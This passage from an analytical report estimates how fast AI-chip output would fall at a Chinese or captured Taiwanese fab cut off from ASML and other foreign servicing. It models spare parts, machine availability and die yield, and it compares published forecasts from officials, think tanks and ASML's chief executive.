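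McGuire reached a similar conclusion about the partial ban, writing that without restrictions on allied servicing, China might be able to maintain its existing 7-nanometre production "for the foreseeable future". He was arguing for tighter controls, so he had some reason to stress the weakness of the existing ones, but the record since then supports his conclusion.

#### The maintenance accident of 2025

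In early 2025, an incident during SMIC's annual maintenance "affected the process accuracy and yield of our products," said its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, quoted in Gao and Yeo's *China's top chipmaker SMIC plunges after projecting lower sales*. Tests also showed that some of the large amount of new equipment SMIC was bringing in did not yet perform well enough. Zhao expected the effects to last another four to five months, according to GMT8 Press' *Q1 yield fluctuations are due to sudden incidents during maintenance* (2025).

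SMIC had forecast first-quarter revenue growth of 6 to 8% but achieved only 1.8% (Shanghai Metals Market, 2025). The shortfall was roughly $90 million to $140 million. Wafer shipments rose 15%, but SMIC earned less for each wafer, partly because of the yield problems and partly because it sold more of its older, smaller wafers. Anyone judging the fabs by wafer shipments alone would have thought they were doing well.

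SMIC then warned that revenue would fall by 4 to 6% in the second quarter. Its later results imply that revenue fell by a little under 2%. A year after the accident, it reported its first $3 billion quarter.

It is unclear whether missing service caused the accident. Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes* suggests that SMIC's own engineers were doing work they weren't formally qualified to do. Electronics Weekly (2025) goes further, saying the problems are "said to have stemmed" from this. Both articles rely on the same report in DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade publication. Zhao did not blame a lack of foreign engineers, and SMIC did not say which lines the accident affected. If it happened in a fab for older chips, American engineers could still have been available.

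The accident still shows that one bad maintenance job can disrupt a large, experienced chipmaker for several months, even one with help from ASML and Tokyo Electron. A fab without that help would probably make more such mistakes and take longer to find the cause. In the first year of a cut-off, temporary losses from botched repairs could matter as much as the steady loss of machines.

### From these cases to a full cut-off

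None of the three companies ever had an EUV machine, and none ran a mature fab that lost all its support. Jinhua came closest to losing all support, but it was never in full production. YMTC and SMIC were in production but kept their lithography support. Forecasts based on these cases would therefore err in different directions.

| Case | As a guide to a captured or isolated EUV fab | As a guide to a Chinese DUV fab under a full allied ban |
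|---|---|---|
| Fujian Jinhua | Could mislead either way | Too pessimistic |
| YMTC | Much too optimistic | Too optimistic |
| SMIC | Much too optimistic | Too optimistic about the machines |

An established Chinese fab would probably last longer than Jinhua's five months, because it has its own process, experienced staff and larger stocks. It is less clear whether an EUV fab would. TSMC's engineers know far more than Jinhua's did, but EUV machines without spare droplet generators could stop in less than five months, and a blockade could cut off chemicals that Jinhua was still receiving.

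YMTC's record is too favourable partly because the company makes flash memory. Flash chips contain spare cells, and their controllers can work around faulty areas, so a moderate rise in defects harms a flash maker less than it would harm a maker of large AI processors. But the record may be too pessimistic for a future ban, because YMTC had only weeks to prepare in 2022, when Chinese suppliers of tools and parts were weaker than they are now.

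SMIC's record is the best starting point for estimating how a Chinese DUV fab would decline, because SMIC makes the same kind of chip with the same kind of machines. The record supports the assumption that etching and deposition capacity would fall slowly after the tool makers left, as long as Chinese parts were available. The assumption is weaker for Tokyo Electron's machines because they never lost support.

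The record provides almost no guidance on lithography, because ASML has continued to support its machines in China since October 2022. The laser in a busy immersion scanner needs service about every ten months, so each one at YMTC and SMIC will have come due four or five times in that period. An estimate of how long the machines would last without service has to come from the wear rates of their parts.

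## Calculating the fall from working tools to working AI chips

To forecast chip output from wear rates, we need to know how many machines still run, how many wafers they can process, and how many chips on each wafer work. We also have to allow for the wafers already in the fab at the cut-off. We show the arithmetic for an invented fab, whose machine counts, spares and failure rates are rounded but realistic in size.

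### How much of the time a machine runs

Availability depends on how long a machine runs before it fails and how long the repair takes:

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean repair time)

Suppose an EUV machine runs for an average of 156 hours before needing a 12-hour repair, so it fails about once a week. Its availability is 156 ÷ 168, or 93%. SemiWiki reported about the same availability for the NXE:3600D in 2022, when DUV machines reached about 95%.

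Slow repairs reduce a machine's availability only slightly if they are rarely needed. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* gives 8 to 10 hours for replacing a mirror in the NXE:3400C. If a machine needs a new mirror every 46 days, taking 48 hours instead would lower its availability by only three or four percentage points.

Waiting for a part can reduce availability far more. *A Model to Study* (Hoover, Jondrow and colleagues, 2002), a paper on US Navy aircraft, divides the time out of service into repair time and waiting time. The average wait per repair is the share of repairs that need a part from outside local stock, multiplied by the time the part takes to arrive. Suppose one repair in 20 on the EUV machine needs such a part. If ASML delivers it within 24 hours, the average wait is 1.2 hours and availability is still 92%. If a smuggler takes 60 days, the average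 wait is 72 hours and availability falls to 65%.

One repair in 20 then causes about 86% of the lost time. Very long stoppages matter even with full support, and van Gerven reports that ASML is trying to reduce them on its High-NA machines. If the part never arrives, the machine does not restart.

The formula gives a long-run average, so it doesn't work for a fab whose stocks are running down. For such a fab, we have to track the number of working parts month by month.

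### From machines to wafers

The invented fab has 20 EUV machines. Each makes 1,500 exposures a day, and each wafer needs 20 of them:

20 machines × 1,500 exposures × 30 days ÷ 20 exposures per wafer = 45,000 wafers a month

At 2,000 exposures a day, the same machines would make 60,000 wafers. The lower rate is closer to what ASML has published. Maas and colleagues reported that 51 EUV machines each exposed more than half a million wafers in 2022, or at least 1,370 a day. Their totals imply an average of about 900 a day for all EUV machines in the field that year, including new ones and those used for research.

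A calculation from a machine's rated speed gives a much higher figure than the roughly 27,000 finished wafers a year that one machine supports in the invented fab. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a paper on AI forecasting, multiplies 160 wafers an hour by 84% uptime, divides by 20 exposures per finished wafer and gets about 60,000 finished wafers a year. That would require more than 3,200 exposures on an average day, but the best machine in Maas and colleagues' data averaged just over 2,900 a day in its record week. Multiplying speed by uptime leaves out the time when a machine is fit to run but waiting for wafers.

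However, output per machine can improve. By 2024, each of TSMC's EUV machines was producing three times as much as in 2019, according to AnandTech.

The number of exposures depends on the chip. TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024) puts it in the high twenties for Samsung's 2-nanometre process. With 27 exposures per wafer, the invented fab would make only about 33,000 wafers a month. The invented fab is a little under a third the size of TSMC's 3-nanometre production, which was nearly 150,000 wafer starts a month in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce.

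The same calculation applies to every group of tools:

capacity of a group = working tools × wafers per tool ÷ passes per wafer

fab output = the lowest capacity of any group

Suppose the fab also has a group of 17 etching chambers that can together process 53,600 wafers a month. The fab can lose two chambers without affecting output, but if a third fails, the etchers can process only about 44,000 and become the bottleneck. If one EUV machine then fails as well, EUV capacity falls to 42,750, and lithography limits the fab again. Output has then fallen by 5%, the same as EUV capacity, although etching capacity has fallen by 18%.

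A real fab has many more groups than this. Someone with its tool list could simulate a cut-off with a model like the one Hassoun and colleagues built. Outsiders don't have the list, so they have to pick the few groups most likely to fail first.

### When the spare parts run out

Suppose each EUV machine contains one critical part, also invented for this example, that lasts six months on average. With 20 machines, about 3.3 of these parts fail each month, so 20 spares last about six months. The droplet generators in older EUV machines last only about a month, so 20 spares of those would run out in about a month.

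Once the fab has fitted its last spare, every further failure stops a machine permanently. If the part is equally likely to fail on any day, whatever its age, its chance of failing on a given day is 1 in 180. The chance that it survives 90 days is 179/180 multiplied by itself 90 times, which is 61%. The general formula is:

share still working = exp(−time since the last spare ÷ mean life)

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Three months after the last spare, exp(−3 ÷ 6) gives the same 61%, or about 12 of the 20 machines.

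Suppose each machine needs three different parts of this kind, and the fab runs out of spares for all three on the same day. A machine runs only if all three parts still work. Three months later, the chance of that is 0.61 × 0.61 × 0.61, or about 22%, so four or five machines are still running.

Cannibalisation keeps many more machines running, because the number that can run then depends only on the scarcest type of part. On average, about 12 parts of each type survive, which suggests that 61% of the machines could run if technicians could move every part freely.

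That estimate is slightly too optimistic, because the number of survivors varies by chance and the type with the fewest survivors limits output. In a fab with 20 machines of each of three types, the number of survivors of each type typically varies by about two. The scarcest type has about ten survivors on average, so about 51% of the machines run. With 200 machines of each type, chance matters less and the figure is about 58%.

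Technicians can't always move a part from one machine to another. Hoover and colleagues note that about a quarter of the parts in an F-16 fighter are hard to cannibalise. Simon (1972) developed a reliability model that allows for such restrictions. When the US Air Force plans its wartime stocks, it marks which parts are fairly easy to swap (Gaver, Isaacson and Abell, 1993, *Estimating Aircraft Recoverable Spares Requirements with Cannibalization of Designated Items*).

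| Part types that technicians can swap | Machines running three months after the last spare |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 22% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | About 51% |
| All three | About 51% |

The last two rows are the same because technicians can leave one type of part where it is and bring the other two to it. If two types can't be moved, a machine can run only if its original parts of both types still work. Having one kind of module that works only in its original machine therefore doesn't reduce the number of working machines, but a second kind would reduce it by several.

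These figures assume that swapping parts takes no time and never damages them. Hoover and colleagues also assume instant swaps and say that a better model would count the extra work. The true result would be worse for a vacuum vessel that takes a day to open, clean and requalify.

### How chance changes the date

The expected number of failures at the fab in six months is 20, but the actual number could easily be 16 or 24. If failures are random, there is only a 56% chance that 20 spares will cover the whole period.

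*Report on the Advanced Linear Collider Study Group (ALEGRO) Workshop 2026* (2026) describes how Britain's Central Laser Facility decides how many spare mirrors and lenses to keep. It estimates how many it will use before new ones can arrive, then adds twice the square root of that number. If 20 failures are expected in six months, this gives 20 + 2 × √20, or about 29 spares, which would be enough with a probability of about 98%. A fab planning for a cut-off of that length, with the same expected failures, would thus need almost 50% more spares than it expects to use.

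The assumption that age makes no difference is also doubtful for parts that wear out. *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016) uses the Weibull formula instead:

share still working = exp(−(age ÷ lifetime)^k)

When k is 1, parts fail at random. When k is larger, few fail early and many fail around the same age. Of parts with a 20-year lifetime, 14% would fail within three years if k were 1, but only 0.3% if k were 3. The difference matters for parts such as stage motors and projection mirrors. A fab with fairly new machines might have almost no trouble with these parts in the first years, while one with old machines could lose several close together.

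For a part with a short life, wear makes the end of the decline steeper. If the six-month parts all lasted exactly six months, and their ages were evenly spread when the spares ran out, half the machines would stop within three months, compared with 39% under random failure. All of them would stop within six months, whereas random failure would leave 37% running.

*Dedicated maintenance and repair shop control for spare parts networks* (2023) notes that research on spare parts usually assumes random failure, although real demand often fits that assumption poorly. Edge rings and droplet generators wear at a fairly steady rate, so the random-failure formula probably overestimates how many machines are still running late in the decline. The formula works better for the thousands of electronic and mechanical parts that seldom fail.

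### From wafers to working chips

A wafer can pass through every machine and still carry few working chips. If defects land at random, the share of chips with no defect is:

yield = exp(−chip area × defect density)

The average number of defects per chip is the chip's area times the defect density. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an area of 814 square millimetres for the die in Nvidia's H100 and H200 AI processors. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, these dies have 0.81 defects on average, and 44% have none. If the density rises to 0.3, the average is 2.4 and only 9% have none. For a phone chip of 100 square millimetres, the same rise lowers the share without defects from 90% to 74%.

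A fab in reasonable condition by ordinary standards can therefore be almost useless for AI chips. *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* (Cutress, 2020) describes anything below 0.5 defects per square centimetre as usually good. At 0.5, fewer than 2% of H100 dies would be free of defects.

Estimates of defect density at leading fabs are much lower. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.15 in an example, and *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) uses 0.1. TSMC's defect density falls as each new process matures, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* shows for four generations. In a cut-off fab, worn chambers and poorly calibrated inspection tools would push it back up, but no public data show how fast.

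The simple formula exaggerates the damage to large chips. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* calls its predictions for them badly pessimistic, because real defects come in clusters. Ten defects on one chip ruin only that chip, while ten spread over ten chips can ruin them all. A common correction, which *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) uses, is:

yield = (1 + chip area × defect density ÷ c)^−c

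A smaller c means more clustering. If c is 2 and defects triple, the yield of the large AI die falls from 51% to 20%, instead of from 44% to 9%. The loss is still much greater than for the phone chip, whose yield falls from 91% to 76%.

#### Chips with some cores switched off

Chipmakers can also sell many large dies that have defects, because an AI processor repeats the same small computing core many times and they can switch off the faulty ones. The H200's die has 144 cores, according to Fan and colleagues, but the product uses only 132. The cores come in pairs, so a die can lose six pairs and still qualify as an H200.

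Suppose cores take up half of the die and any defect in the other half ruins it. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the half without cores has 0.41 defects on average, and 67% of dies have none there. Nearly all of these dies are saleable, because defects almost never affect more than six pairs of cores.

| Defects per cm² | Phone chip, 100 mm² | AI die, no defects allowed | AI die, faulty cores switched off |
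|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 44% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 44% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 9% | 29% |

Switching off cores more than triples the yield at the highest defect density. The benefit depends on how much of the die can tolerate a defect. Memory on the chip often has spare sections too, so the assumed share of half may be too low. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) also simulates whether enough working cores can still communicate through the remaining connections.

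An occupier short of chips could also accept worse ones. Nvidia already sells a version of the H100 with only 114 of its 144 cores in use. Accepting such chips would save few extra dies if defects were scattered randomly, since hardly any dies would have more than six faulty pairs of cores. It would save more if defects were clustered. Among 28 H200s that Fan and colleagues measured, one had a section with only 10 of its 18 cores in use.

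Newer processors such as Nvidia's B200 combine two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, and both must work. If the maker tests dies before packaging, it can pair good dies with each other and avoid losing them to defective ones. If the test equipment failed and the maker had to pair dies without testing them, only 44% of pairs would work at a die yield of 67%.

The *Comparison* counts 72 H100 dies on a wafer. If the invented fab made only H100 dies, its 45,000 wafers a month would yield about 2.2 million saleable dies at 0.1 defects per square centimetre and about 950,000 at 0.3. That rise in defects would cut saleable output by more than half even if every machine kept running. Packaging and final testing would reduce both figures a little further.

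### Wafers already in the fab

If a wafer takes three months, the invented fab has 135,000 wafers in progress at any time. As in the calculation for a remote shutdown, we can assume that a wafer passes its last EUV layer halfway through. The number of wafers finished today therefore depends on how many EUV machines were running six weeks ago. The defects on those wafers built up over the past three months, so on average they reflect the condition of the tools about six weeks ago. We can allow for both delays by calculating the output on each date from the state of the fab six weeks earlier.

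The delay grows if managers keep starting wafers at the old rate. The average cycle time equals the number of wafers in progress divided by the number finished each month. If 135,000 wafers remain in the fab while output falls to 22,500 a month, the average rises from three months to six. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis that uses data from a Bosch chip plant in Germany, states that long cycle times also increase the risk of contamination. Managers would do better to start fewer wafers as machines fail, which would also save photoresist.

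### The combined estimate

The steps combine into one formula:

AI chip output, as a share of normal = share of EUV machines running × yield ÷ normal yield, both taken 1.5 months earlier

We can apply it with three sets of assumptions. In each, the machines need three critical parts, defects start at 0.1 per square centimetre, and half the area of an AI die can tolerate defects.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
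|---|---|---|---|
| Mean life of each critical part | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Spares of each type | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Time until the spares run out | 1.5 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Swapping parts between machines | None | Free | Free |
| Monthly rise in defects per cm² | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

The results are shares of normal AI chip output:

| Months after the cut-off | Low | Middle | High |
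|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 83% | 91% | 97% |
| 6 | 3% | 76% | 91% |
| 12 | Under 1% | 25% | 81% |
| 24 | Under 1% | 2% | 26% |

In the middle case, chips finished at 12 months reflect the fab's condition at 10.5 months, 4.5 months after the spares ran out. The share of machines running is then exp(−4.5 ÷ 6), or 47%. Defects have risen to about 0.26 per square centimetre, which cuts the yield from 67% to 35%, or 53% of normal. Multiplying 47% by 53% gives an output of working chips that is 25% of normal.

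The table uses averages. With only 20 machines, allowing for chance shortages of the scarcest part would lower the middle figure at 12 months from 25% to roughly 20%. The table also assumes that EUV remains the bottleneck and that process materials keep arriving. If the fab ran out of edge rings or photoresist in the second month, its output would collapse in all three cases. If a remote shutdown succeeded on the first day, output would still be normal at one month but zero at three.

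### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the middle case, where output after 12 months is 25% of normal.

| Assumption changed | Output in the worse case | Output in the better case |
|---|---|---|
| Mean part life of 3 or 12 months, instead of 6 | 4% | 53% |
| 10 or 40 spares of each type, instead of 20 | 15% | 53% |
| No swapping, instead of free swapping | 6% | – |
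| Defects rising by 0.03 or 0.0075 a month, instead of 0.015 | 13% | 34% |
| Cycle time of 1.5 or 6 months, instead of 3 | 21% | 35% |

Part life matters most because doubling it makes the stock of spares last twice as long and halves the rate at which machines stop once the spares run out. ASML's published measurements narrow the range of possible lifetimes for droplet generators and collectors, but not for most other parts. The size of the stock, which fabs keep secret, matters second most among the assumptions that could be wrong in either direction.

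A longer cycle time makes output on a given date look better only because the chips entered the fab earlier, not because any machine lasts longer.

Different factors matter most in the first months. Three months after the cutoff in the middle case, halving either the part life or the stock of spares would not change chip output, because the chips being finished then had passed through the EUV machines before any spares ran out. Only the rise in defects would have reduced output by then. An observer looking for early signs of decline would therefore learn more from the fab's yield than from the number of working machines.

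Output also depends on the type of chip. At 12 months in the middle case, output of the small phone chip would be 40% of normal, compared with 25% for the AI chip. A government that could use both might switch the fab to smaller chips as defects rose.

### When some parts still arrive

A Chinese DUV fab under a service ban could still get copied or smuggled parts, so its output need not fall to zero. The number of machines it could keep running is:

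machines sustained = replacement parts arriving each month × mean life in months

Suppose the fab has 40 immersion machines, and their laser chambers last 18 months. It needs 2.2 new chambers a month to keep them all running. If it can get only one a month, the number of working machines will settle at 18. The fall is slow because the chambers last so long, so about 29 machines would still be working a year after the stock of spare chambers runs out. If the substitute chambers last only half as long as the originals, the number will settle at nine.

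Losing a machine also reduces output less in a DUV fab than in an EUV fab. At 100,000 exposures a month per machine and 110 exposures per wafer, the 40 DUV machines can print about 36,000 wafers a month, or about 900 each. One EUV machine in the invented fab accounts for 2,250.

### Common mistakes in such estimates

An average over all the tools in a fab can hide the bottleneck. If nine groups of tools keep their full capacity and the tenth loses half, average capacity is 95%, but output may be only 50%. Averages within a group can also mislead. If the fab has to send each wafer back to the same machine to keep its layers aligned, wafers tied to an unreliable machine will wait much longer than the group's average availability suggests.

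Forecasts that count wafers and ignore yield can overestimate AI chip output by about a factor of two. In the middle case, after a year the fab finishes 47% of its normal number of wafers but only 25% of its normal number of AI chips.

Because the parts differ in age, their failures are spread over months, so it is also a mistake to treat a part's lifetime as the date on which the whole fab stops. The spread gives the fab's technicians time to learn which faults to expect.

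Failures are not fully independent either. *A study of variability induced by events dependency in microelectronic production* (2017) used a year of stoppages from each of 19 tools in a working fab to compare simulations that kept the real sequence of stoppages with simulations that drew the same stoppages at random. For 13 of the tools, wafers took longer with the real sequence. A power cut or a batch of contaminated gas could also stop many tools at once, which none of the formulas above allows for.

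Finally, idle tools wear less. Fab simulations can account for this. In some scenarios in *A Temporal Convolutional Network with Multi-Head Attention Model* (2026), a machine goes for repair after a set number of wafer batches instead of a set time. If broken etchers halved the invented fab's output, its EUV machines would print half as many wafers, and their parts that wear with use would last about twice as long.

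For these parts, the stock limits the total number of wafers the fab can make. If one type of part is the only constraint, the fab's 20 installed parts and 20 spares can support about 540,000 wafers, or a year of normal output. The fab could make those wafers at full speed, or at half that rate for twice as long. An occupier who expected new parts within two years might choose the slower rate, and an outside observer would then see output fall by half at once.

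## How long a captured or sanctioned fab would last: published estimates compared

In the invented fab, AI chip output falls to half of normal after about three and a half months in the low case, nine months in the middle case and 18 months in the high case. Published estimates are rarely this specific. Most come from people arguing for a policy or trying to deter an invasion, and several are predictions that machines will stop, with no timeframe.

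### A seized Taiwanese fab

The best-known statement comes from Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman until 2024. "If there is a military invasion you will render TSMC factory non-operable," he told CNN, according to the Bangkok Post. CNN first broadcast the interview in the summer of 2022, though the newspaper dates it to September. Liu explained that a fab needs constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and diagnostic software.

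Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told lawmakers in October 2022 that TSMC could not keep producing without foreign equipment and components such as ASML's, so nobody would need to destroy the fabs in a war. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg in May 2024 that EUV machines need such frequent upkeep that they "quickly" stop working without ASML's parts.

Liu and Chen both had reason to convince Beijing that it would gain nothing by seizing the fabs, and the assurances that Bloomberg's sources described had the same purpose, though all three claims could still be true. Droplet generators wear out, which supports the claim about EUV machines if the fab has few spares. But none of the three statements gives an estimate of how long a fab would last, and later research does not seem to have supplied one. Gilli and colleagues argue that having an EUV machine does not mean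 being able to maintain it, but they don't estimate how long a captured one would run.

#### Whether the engineers stay

Liu's argument concerns what the fab imports, but a captured fab could also lose the people who do its repairs, and this could reduce output sooner than a shortage of parts. In the earlier example, an EUV machine ran for 156 hours between faults, took 12 hours to repair, and was available 93% of the time. If the experienced engineers left and the average repair took four days, availability would fall to 62%, and the fab would lose a third of its EUV capacity even with no shortage of parts.

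TSMC's technicians would be the most valuable people to an occupier, since they already do some of the maintenance. Most of Fujian Jinhua's Taiwanese engineers went home within about two months, but they were free to leave. An occupier could stop TSMC's staff from leaving but could not easily make them work well. A technician could contaminate a mirror on purpose and call it an accident, and the occupier would have few experts who could tell the difference.

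#### What the occupier's own tool industry could do

China's tool makers could not replace the EUV machines in time. UBS analysts expect no viable Chinese alternative within a decade, according to TNW. McGuire cites an estimate by ASML's chief executive that China needs 10 to 15 years to match the company's most advanced machines. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts commercial use of the reported Chinese prototype no earlier than 2030. Even if replacements took half as long as these three estimates suggest, the captured machines would stop years before any arrived.

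Chinese firms could help much more with the rest of the fab. They could supply edge rings, cleaning parts and many chemicals, so a shortage of these would be less likely to stop the fab before the EUV machines failed. Chinese engineers could also move the captured DUV immersion machines to the mainland, or strip them for parts that Chinese fabs need. A seizure could therefore prolong the life of SMIC's machines even if TSMC's fabs made no more AI chips.

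### The case that Chinese DUV machines would stop

McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that without ASML's servicing, China "likely could not continue to operate its DUV lithography machines". He gave no timeframe and cited no source. He had an interest in this conclusion because he was urging Congress to align allied controls with American ones, and a service ban is more attractive if the machines depend on ASML. However, his years in government also gave him access to expertise that most commentators lack.

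A month later, CNAS wrote that cutting China off from regular maintenance would "significantly degrade its DUVi fleet in just a year" (DUVi means DUV immersion machines). It based this on an unnamed semiconductor expert, who said ASML needs to service its machines about every six months. CNAS, which also wants a service ban, does not explain how missed maintenance would degrade the fleet.

The six-month figure now carries more weight than it deserves. The American Enterprise Institute repeated it in April 2026 but cited only CNAS, so both publications rely on the same unnamed expert. The earlier estimate that China's fleet would need about two service visits a day also relies on this figure. Six months is plausible, though somewhat shorter than the service intervals Cymer has given for its lasers.

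ChinaTalk reports a harsher forecast from "some experts", who suggest that all the tools ASML and Tokyo Electron now support would be inoperable within a year. It says both companies keep full-time staff at the fabs to calibrate tools, swap parts and do preventive maintenance. ChinaTalk also expects that any tool that went down would not run again.

The laser chambers in immersion machines provide a rough test of these forecasts. Suppose a fab has 40 machines, each chamber lasts 18 months on average, and deliveries of new chambers stop on the first day. If chambers fail at random, about 20 machines still have a working one after a year. If every chamber lasts exactly 18 months and their ages are evenly spread, about 13 do. Both results would count as the significant degradation CNAS predicted, but not as a complete stop.

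Every machine would be out of use within a year only if each needed a part or adjustment in that time that nobody in China could provide. This could happen if a missed six-month service stopped a machine at once, but immersion lasers usually lose quality gradually, and fabs have had time to buy spares. With nine months' stock of chambers, about 34 of the 40 machines would still have a working laser after a year.

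CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* predicts that if ASML abruptly stopped servicing tools at the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, their capacity would fall and memory prices would rise, but it gives no timeline. The paper focuses on the effect on Western buyers during a memory shortage, so unlike CNAS, it treats the damage as a drawback of the policy.

### Fouquet's argument that others would take over

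Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, gave the opposite answer in November 2026, in a discussion with Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, at an event held by the news organisation Semafor. Fouquet said that if ASML left its Chinese customers' fabs, someone would immediately start servicing the machines under another brand. The machines would not necessarily stop, he said, but ASML would lose control of them. The fullest account is by 王 (2026), in *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*, for the Chinese news site Guancha.

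He added that some of ASML's peers had already lost the right to service their machines, and that the fabs using those machines were still running. He was almost certainly referring to the American tool makers that withdrew in 2022.

McGuire draws the opposite conclusion from the experience of those fabs. He attributes the survival and growth of China's advanced fabs partly to continued Dutch and Japanese support. Both men can be right about the past, because the fabs lost support for their etching machines but not for their immersion lithography machines. Chinese companies already made etching machines when Lam and Applied Materials withdrew, and could learn to supply parts for the American ones. No Chinese company had comparable experience with immersion lithography, but ASML kept those machines running. Fouquet's precedent therefore shows that someone would probably offer to service ASML's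 machines, but not how well they would do it.

#### What ASML stands to lose

ASML would lose money under a service ban. China provided 33% of its revenue in 2025, according to 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), and servicing brings in steadier income than machine sales. Zhang (2026) reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, written for the Chinese state-run Global Times, that ASML expects China's share to fall to about 20% in 2026. Zhang also reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development of competing machines.

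Fouquet's message in November also differed from what ASML had said that summer, when it denied that an EUV machine had reached China and argued that its machines need constant servicing. Both statements can be true, since an immersion machine is simpler than an EUV machine, but each was the more convenient one for ASML at the time.

Still, Fouquet had a commercial reason not to exaggerate how easily others could service the machines. Telling customers they can do without its engineers weakens a company's position when it negotiates service contracts. His prediction therefore deserves some weight, though "immediately" fits the arrival of technicians better than the arrival of parts.

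#### Who would do the work

An earlier 快科技 article suggests Nikon, Canon and Chinese firms as possible replacements for ASML. Canon makes no immersion machines, and Nikon's experience is with its own design. Both are Japanese, so a full allied ban would stop them from helping an advanced Chinese fab. That leaves Chinese companies and former ASML engineers.

According to Tom's Hardware, independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, already install and calibrate the upgrades that Chinese fabs add to their older ASML machines. ASML's staff do not take part. This is the best public evidence for Fouquet's view, because calibrating a new stage or sensor is one of the harder jobs after a cut-off. It does not explain how fabs would get lasers, lenses and specialised electronics.

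Spare parts can reach older machines without ASML's approval. A reader's comment under Graphien's 2024 article cites a report by the Dutch news site NL Times that Russia was using old ASML machines to make chips for weapons. The reader adds that Russia apparently gets the parts mostly through China. Parts for old machines that make coarser chips are much easier to get than parts for SMIC's immersion machines, and more of them are available second-hand.

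The lithography engineer @lithos_graphein agrees with Fouquet that a Chinese company would take over, but opposes the ban in order to preserve Western control of lithography. The engineer says that waiting favors the United States, because the chips China can make with its present machines will become obsolete even without a ban. This argument is mainly about the next decade and is compatible with a ban causing a serious loss of output in its first year or two.

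#### What "control" means

While ASML services a machine, it knows the machine's condition and location. It may also be able to restrict what the machine does. In 2024, Graphien suggested that ASML could bring the banned immersion machines within the export limits by sending a software update that worsened their overlay. The machines would still print ordinary chips but would no longer align layers well enough for the most advanced ones.

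Such an update could end a fab's AI chip production much faster than wear would. It is only a suggestion, and a reader objected that Chinese programmers could probably restore the original performance. But ASML would need access to the machine to try it, so a government that ended servicing would give up this option in return for a slower and less certain decline.

### Forecasts for 2025

Two forecasts followed Bloomberg's report in August 2024 that some of ASML's Dutch licences would lapse at the end of the year. Evertiq's *ASML’s China business faces more curbs from Dutch government* said the affected machines "will become inoperable from 2025". Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* more cautiously said that some equipment could be unusable by then and that SMIC might lose its 7- and 5-nanometre production. Both articles are based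 on the Bloomberg report, so their forecasts are not independent.

Graphien, writing around September 2024, expected the machines to run "well into 2025 and perhaps beyond". Graphien noted that Dutch licences covered physical goods but not technical services, so ASML's engineers might have been free to keep working. Graphien thought withholding parts from the banned machines would be fairly easy, because ASML keeps track of every machine. But most parts also fit permitted machines, so ASML would have had to know where each part was going.

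All these forecasts assume a servicing cutoff that never happened. McGuire reported in November 2025 that allied firms still had staff at SMIC's and Huawei's fabs, and CNAS wrote the next month that ASML was "actively" servicing machines in China. In August 2026, TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* said Washington was still preparing to demand a near-total ban. 快科技 reported that an end to servicing was still under discussion as of 24 November.

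SMIC's continued production in 2025 and 2026 therefore neither confirms nor refutes the forecasts. If the licences had lapsed, Graphien's forecast would probably have been closer than Evertiq's, which requires machines to fail almost as soon as they lose their licences. Only about a tenth of the lasers would have been due for service in January 2025, and most of those would have kept working for a while.

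### The published answers side by side

The table gives the time each source states and the assumption that produces it.

| Source and date | Fab or machines | Stated time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Liu, 2022, in the Bangkok Post | Seized TSMC fabs | None | Nobody replaces foreign parts, materials and software |
| Chen Ming-tong, October 2022 | Seized TSMC fabs | None | Foreign tools and components have no substitute |
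| Bloomberg's sources, May 2024, in the Bangkok Post | EUV machines in Taiwan | "Quickly" | The fab has few spare parts |
| Evertiq, 2024 | ASML machines in China affected by expiring licences | From 2025 | Machines fail soon after support ends |
| Tom's Hardware, 2024 | Same | Some by 2025 | Same |
| Graphien, about September 2024 | Same | Well into 2025, perhaps beyond | Machines run for months without service, and parts last longer |
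| McGuire, November 2025 | Chinese DUV machines | None | Nobody can replace ASML's service |
| CNAS, December 2025 | Chinese immersion machines | Significantly degraded in a year | Only ASML can do the six-monthly maintenance |
| Experts cited by ChinaTalk, 2026 | ASML and Tokyo Electron tools in China | All inoperable within a year | A tool that stops cannot be restarted |
| CSIS, 2026 | CXMT and YMTC | None, but capacity falls | Servicing ends abruptly |
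| Fouquet, November 2026, in 王 | Chinese DUV machines | They need not stop | Another firm takes over at once |
| @lithos_graphein, November 2026 | Chinese immersion machines | None | A Chinese tool maker gains access to machines and data |

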